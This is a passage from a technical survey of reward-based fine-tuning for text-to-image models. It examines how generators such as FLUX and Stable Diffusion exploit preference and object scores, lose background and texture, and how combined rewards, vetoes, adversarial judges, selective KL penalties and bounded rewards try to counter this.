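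UniGenBench gives mixed results for two damaged models. *Pref-GRPO* reports that FLUX.1-dev's overall score fell from 61.3 to 58.8 after training on HPSv2, which had made its pictures over-saturated. The largest drop was in style, from 83.9 to 75.2. UniGenBench therefore detected a problem that the other preference scores had missed. But after training on UnifiedReward, which had made the pictures unnaturally dark, both scores rose above the original model's, to 63.6 overall and 86.1 for style. The style points check whether a picture follows the style in the prompt, so a watercolour that is much too dark can still earn them.

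A checklist would probably also catch only some of the damage in a flat picture. The picture would lose marks if the prompt asked for a photograph or rough stone and an item on the list checked for it, but not for a bare wall behind a character if the list didn't cover the surroundings. *DynEval* comes closer to what is needed because it rates image quality as well as prompt match. Over-optimised checkpoints with known damage would be a good test for it.

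### The missing direct measure

No published study appears to measure how much background or texture a reward-trained generator has lost, or how much of the frame its subject fills.

The closest thing to a direct measure comes from *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies generators that learn from a critic's rewritten prompts instead of from a score. When a picture doesn't match its prompt, the critic, a vision-language model, writes a longer description, and the generator learns to draw from the short prompt what it would have drawn from the long one. The critic often adds details that nobody requested. When asked to correct a picture of "four brown monkeys", it added a mossy log and golden sunset light.

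To see whether such habits pass to the generator, Li and colleagues told the critic to include warm sunset light in every rewritten scene. A separate vision-language model then checked the trained generator's pictures for sunsets. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the share of pictures with a sunset rose from 2.2% to over 80% by the fifth round under two existing methods. Their own method, which isolates the correction by comparing two long descriptions that differ only in the mistake, kept the share below 4%. Results from a second judge model correlated with these at 0.98.

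This measures unrequested scenery that training has added, but the same approach should also work for detail that training has removed. A vision-language model could check pictures from the base model and the trained model for a recognisable setting behind the objects, or for visible texture in the fur. A fall from 90% to 20% in the share of pictures that pass would be much easier to interpret than a drop of 0.15 in a style rating. Someone would first have to compare the model's answers with people's, since such models miss faults too.

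Measuring the size of the subject would take even less work. The object detector already outlines each object, and many OCR programs return a box around each piece of text. Dividing the outlined area by the area of the picture gives the subject's share of the frame. In a picture 512 pixels square, a 128-by-64-pixel box of lettering covers 3% of the frame, and a 480-by-300 box covers 55%. The detector could also count objects that the prompt didn't name, such as the chairs and cups that the base model put around the wine glass. A developer could record both numbers at every checkpoint without adding another scorer, and compare them with the base model's for the same prompts and starting noise.

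Texture is harder to measure, because noise also raises both the JPEG file sizes that Ba and colleagues used and the measure of brightness changes that Tan and colleagues used. A trained model that replaced brickwork with stripes might appear to have gained detail. People can tell the difference, but only if they are asked the right question. The human raters in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) judged images on "Subject Clarity and Detail Complexity", which covers whether the main subject is clear and detailed, so a sharp, detailed sign that fills the frame could score well.

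## Adding picture quality to the reward

If a developer can use a second score to detect that pictures are getting worse, that score can also be part of the reward. A detailed picture could then receive a higher reward than a flat drawing of the same objects. The simplest method is to add several scores together.

### What a sum of scores costs

Ping and colleagues trained generators on the GenEval 2 score alone, and then on GenEval 2, CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 together. For the combined reward, they calculated a separate advantage for each score and added the four with equal weight. The table shows results for their Flow-DPPO method with Wang and Yu's cleaner sampling. The CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 results come from general prompts outside the benchmark.

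| Generator | Reward | GenEval 2 | CLIP | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 12.4 | 0.244 | 19.99 | 0.210 |
| | GenEval 2 | 84.1 | 0.272 | 20.50 | 0.246 |
| | All four | 51.6 | 0.279 | 22.51 | 0.361 |
| FLUX.2-klein | None | 25.4 | 0.254 | 20.05 | 0.230 |
| | GenEval 2 | 92.6 | 0.265 | 20.79 | 0.272 |
| | All four | 55.2 | 0.287 | 22.97 | 0.370 |

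The added scores rose, but the models met the prompts' requirements much less reliably. GenEval 2 fell by 17 to 38 points in all eleven comparisons across the two generators and the various training methods. Giving the scores equal weight helps explain this. Suppose a prompt asks for three pink pigs, and one picture shows three on a plain background while another shows five in a beautiful meadow. If the first picture has an advantage of +1 on GenEval 2 and −1 on each of the other three scores, its total is −2, so training favours the picture with five pigs.

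CLIP and GenEval 2 are both meant to measure how well a picture matches its prompt. When the other rewards were added, FLUX.2-klein's CLIP score on the benchmark's own prompts rose from 0.315 to 0.386, while its GenEval 2 score fell by 37 points.

The extra scores didn't keep the models close to the base model either. In nine of ten comparisons, the model trained on all four scores ended further from it than the one trained on GenEval 2 alone. Ping and colleagues also found that FLUX.2-klein exploited PickScore and HPSv2 early in training. The combined reward still needed a moderate KL penalty, which reduced this exploitation and raised the final GenEval 2 score.

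The evidence that the combined reward improved the pictures comes from the same scorers that were used to compute the reward. Ping and colleagues did not measure background, texture or subject size in these runs, and no people rated the results.

### When more scorers share a blind spot

Adding scores, like averaging them, doesn't help where the scorers all have the same flaw. If each one scores plain pictures slightly higher, adding the scores makes that advantage larger.

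Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, provide a practical test. They trained FLUX.2-dev, a newer and larger relative of FLUX.1-dev, on several combinations of rewards. One was an existing recipe that uses PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP throughout and adds the original GenEval reward and a text reward in separate stages. The others drew on three components:

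- a preference scorer trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people choose between pictures from two unnamed models;
- a match score, the share of an average of 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt that a vision-language model answers yes;
- a constraint score, from questions about whether the picture contains things it shouldn't.

Two AI judges compared each trained model's pictures with the untrained model's on 1,000 prompts. A win rate of 50% means no overall improvement.

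| Reward | Wins, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Wins, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five existing scorers | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Match alone | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Arena preference alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and match | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Preference, match and constraint on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Preference, match and constraint on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.1% |

The model trained on five scorers did worse than the model it started from, and both judges rated it below the model trained on Arena preference alone. PickScore and HPSv2 are retrained versions of CLIP, so three of the five scorers are closely related. The recipe was also developed for a different generator, which may partly explain the poor result. Still, scoring preference, objects and lettering didn't guarantee better pictures.

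The preference and match scores worked much better together than separately. With preference alone, the generator increasingly left out things the prompt asked for. With match alone, the example pictures lost detail and also the prompt's style and scenery, which the questions were supposed to cover too.

### A reward for removing scenery

Adding another scorer can cause the damage that developers want to prevent, as the constraint score did. One of its standard questions is whether the picture is free of prominent objects, scenery and decoration that the prompt didn't request. A bear on a white background passes more easily than a bear in a forest. When Ban and colleagues applied the constraint to every prompt, unwanted decorations disappeared, but so did harmless background detail, and one example was left with a flat white background.

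They solved this by applying the constraint only when a prompt leaves little room for additions. A language model labelled 3,140 of the 10,000 training prompts as strict, such as one for a pixel-art spaceship with "no background". It labelled "cat in red moccasins" as open, so the generator could add a room or a garden without lowering its score. With this gate, the example pictures have background detail again.

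In a check of 400 prompts, people disagreed with 20 of the 120 that the language model had labelled strict. On prompts like those 20, the constraint can still penalise scenery that the user would have welcomed. The gate also stops the reward from penalising a background but doesn't reward the generator for drawing one.

This is one of the few studies to show scenery disappearing and returning as the reward changes, but it shows this only through examples. The win rates measure overall preference, not how often the images kept their backgrounds.

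### How the generator exploited the combined reward

The combined reward also had weaknesses. When trained on both the preference and match scores, the generator sometimes added objects that made the answers to the questions more obvious. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the trained model also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table.

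Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the best model trained with the gated constraint. The two recurring problems were unrequested, garbled lettering and photographic pictures where the prompt asked for an illustration. The researchers built a detector for each. The second compares the picture with one from the untrained model, because it is hard to tell from a single picture whether a model has drifted towards photography.

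They used the detectors as a veto. With z as a picture's normalised preference score and v equal to 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the new preference score is

z′ = z − v · max(z, 0)

If a picture has garbled text, the veto lowers a preference score of +1.2 to 0 but leaves a score of −0.5 unchanged. Pictures without the fault get no bonus. Ban and colleagues also tried adding the detectors' results to the reward as another score. The win rate under Gemini was 52.6% with this method and 63.5% with the veto. They argue that an added score gives the generator one more target to exploit.

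Even so, the model trained with the veto didn't improve on the 64.2% win rate of the model trained without it. The two models failed on different prompts, and averaging their trained weights raised the win rate to 66.0%.

Voters on Arena also preferred the trained models. The averaged FLUX.2-dev model scored 69 points higher than the original, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram-4, a stronger open model, gained about 20 points, which means winning 53% of comparisons, but the error margins were nearly as large as the gain. Training had made Ideogram-4 worse at rendering text, so Ban and colleagues added a text-reading reward to all its runs.

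### A judge that learns during training

A fixed scorer keeps the same weaknesses however often the generator exploits them. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore used a method called Adv-GRPO, which retrains the scorer while the generator trains. Their generator was Stable Diffusion 3, and a stronger model, Qwen-Image, made eight reference pictures for each prompt.

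In the PickScore version, the generator trains as usual until its pictures score higher on average than the references. Mao and colleagues treat this as a sign that the generator is exploiting the scorer, since they consider the references better pictures. They then retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score references high and generated pictures low. The generator resumes training with the revised scorer, and the process repeats whenever its pictures outscore the references again.

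Another version replaces PickScore with DINOv2, an image-recognition network. DINOv2 itself stays fixed, and a small classifier h on top of it learns to recognise references by minimising

L = max(0, 1 − h(reference)) + max(0, 1 + h(generated))

The classifier's loss is zero once it scores references at least +1 and generated pictures at most −1. The generator is rewarded for pictures that the classifier scores like references. The supplement to *The Image as Its Own Reward* lists ten classifier updates for every generator update.

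The classifier scores the whole picture, with a weight of 0.7, and randomly chosen patches, with a weight of 0.3. It is better suited to catching lost detail than an object check, because a patch of flat brown fur could reveal that a picture was generated even if the bear is easy to recognise. An empty background could also reveal this, if the reference pictures have full ones. But the classifier learns any difference between the generated and reference pictures, so when Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw anime.

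The paper's summary gives win rates of 70.0% for quality and 72.4% for aesthetics, but these come from different experiments. The first compares the PickScore version with Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore, and the second compares the DINOv2 version with the base model, Stable Diffusion 3. A model can beat Flow-GRPO without preserving what the base model could do. The PickScore version beat the base model on aesthetics but lost to it on quality, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the scorer's bias remains.

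The number of votes is also unclear. The paper reports 12,000 judgements, but its supplement describes 100 questions with three annotators each, or 300 annotations. If those were spread evenly over the ten comparisons, each percentage would be based on about 30 annotations and have a margin of error of around 16 points.

The DINOv2 version improved only modestly on specific tasks. Its GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.69 and its text score from 0.59 to 0.69, far below the 0.9 or more that direct training on those rewards can reach. For text, Mao and colleagues also combined the OCR reward with CLIP's measure of a picture's similarity to a reference. This matched Flow-GRPO's score of 0.91, and participants preferred its aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons with Flow-GRPO. However, aesthetics still fell slightly below the base model's. The judge also stays fixed in this version, because an OCR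 rule can't be retrained.

They also report that a KL penalty worked badly, leaving PickScore at 21.84, barely above the base model's 21.70. Jie Liu and colleagues reached 23.31 with a penalty on a similar generator, so the penalty behind the 21.84 score was probably too strong for a fair comparison.

Mao and colleagues describe richer backgrounds with the DINOv2 judge, and their example pictures support this, but they didn't measure background richness. In the human study, they asked participants about quality, aesthetics and prompt match, but not about missing scenery or oversized subjects.

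### Penalising only suspicious pictures

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, keep the original reward and use other scorers only to decide when to distrust it. Every picture in a batch gets a win rate w, the share of the other pictures that it beats on a given score. The suspicion score is

U = w(reward) − average of w(aesthetic score) and w(ImageReward)

Suppose 60% of the pictures pass the object check. A silhouette that passes beats the 40% that fail, so its win rate on the check is 0.40. If it beats only 10% of the pictures on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward, its average win rate on those two is 0.15, and U is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. A detailed forest scene that also passes but beats 80% and 70% has a U of 0.40 − 0.75 = −0.35. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the pictures with the highest U, about a tenth of the batch.

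When nearly every picture passes, the object score hardly affects this ranking. The penalty then falls mainly on the pictures that the other two scorers rate lowest, which may be useful if they give flat pictures low scores. In Hong and colleagues' test, though, the faulty picture got the higher aesthetic score more often than the sound one did, so the aesthetic score isn't a reliable way to catch faults.

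GARDO also updates the penalty's reference model. It replaces the old reference with the current generator when the generator has moved far enough from it, or after a set number of steps. This lets training continue without an ever-growing penalty, but the penalty no longer protects scenery lost before the update.

To encourage variety, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, measured using DINOv3 features. It leaves other advantages unchanged, so an unusual picture counts for more only if it also scored above average. When every picture in a group passes and all the advantages are zero, multiplying has no effect, but the bonus that Passaro and colleagues add can still encourage variety.

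The table shows Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps on the object reward.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| Ordinary penalty of 0.01, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
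| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised model's object score while avoiding about 85% of its loss on HPSv3. The GARDO paper (He et al.) also lists the aesthetic score and ImageReward among the measures not used in training, but GARDO uses both to choose which pictures to penalise. HPSv3 and PickScore are better evidence, though GARDO scored slightly below the base model on both.

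The ordinary penalty looks worse on GenEval partly because every run stopped at 2,000 steps. Jie Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 with an ordinary penalty by training longer. GARDO's clearest advantage is therefore speed. It may also restrict useful changes less than the ordinary penalty does. After training on up to nine objects, a model trained with GARDO correctly drew ten objects 38% of the time, compared with 28% without a penalty and 9% with an ordinary penalty of 0.04.

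He and colleagues also tried adding the aesthetic score and ImageReward directly to the reward, weighting each at 0.1 and the text score at 0.8. The text score then rose much more slowly than it did with GARDO.

The paper's example pictures have fewer blurred backgrounds and artefacts than pictures from training without the penalty. As with Adv-GRPO, the measured improvements are in general ratings and variety, not in the amount of detail or subject size.

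### Stopping at a target

A reward can also flatten out once it is high enough. Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, replace a learned score R with

B(R) = −η · log(1 + exp((T − R)/η))

where T is the target and η controls how gradually the reward levels off. They set T at the 75th percentile of the scores that real examples receive, and η at about half the spread of the middle 50% of those scores. If T is 4 and η is 1, raising R from 1 to 2 adds 0.92 to the reward, while raising it from 6 to 7 adds only 0.08.

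Flow-GRPO's usual advantage would undo this because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. Weng and colleagues instead divide by a number that stays fixed during each training stage, so differences above the target have little effect.

The rewards were for visual attributes such as an oil-painting style, not for matching a prompt. One test, on anime video, trained the generator directly on the scorer's gradients. A separate evaluator scored anime style at 59.3 for the base model, 69.5 for the model trained on the raw reward and 68.7 for the model trained on the bounded reward. The bound lowered the style score only slightly and raised the prompt-match rating from 3.97 to 4.14. It also raised the aesthetic rating, though not to the base model's level. For still pictures in oil-painting and faded vintage styles, the bound prevented a late fall in HPSv3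 and two other quality ratings. Example frames from the anime test show subjects and scenery better preserved with the bound, but neither was measured.

A bound alone wouldn't fix the object or text rewards. Both already stop at 1, and FLUX.1-dev's lettering was crowding out scenes at a text score of only 0.87. Bounds seem more useful for preference scorers, where extra saturation can keep raising the reward. Mao and colleagues noticed that these scorers give many good reference pictures low scores, so a target based on those pictures would stop training well before the model reached the highest scores. Nobody has yet tested this with PickScore or HPSv2.
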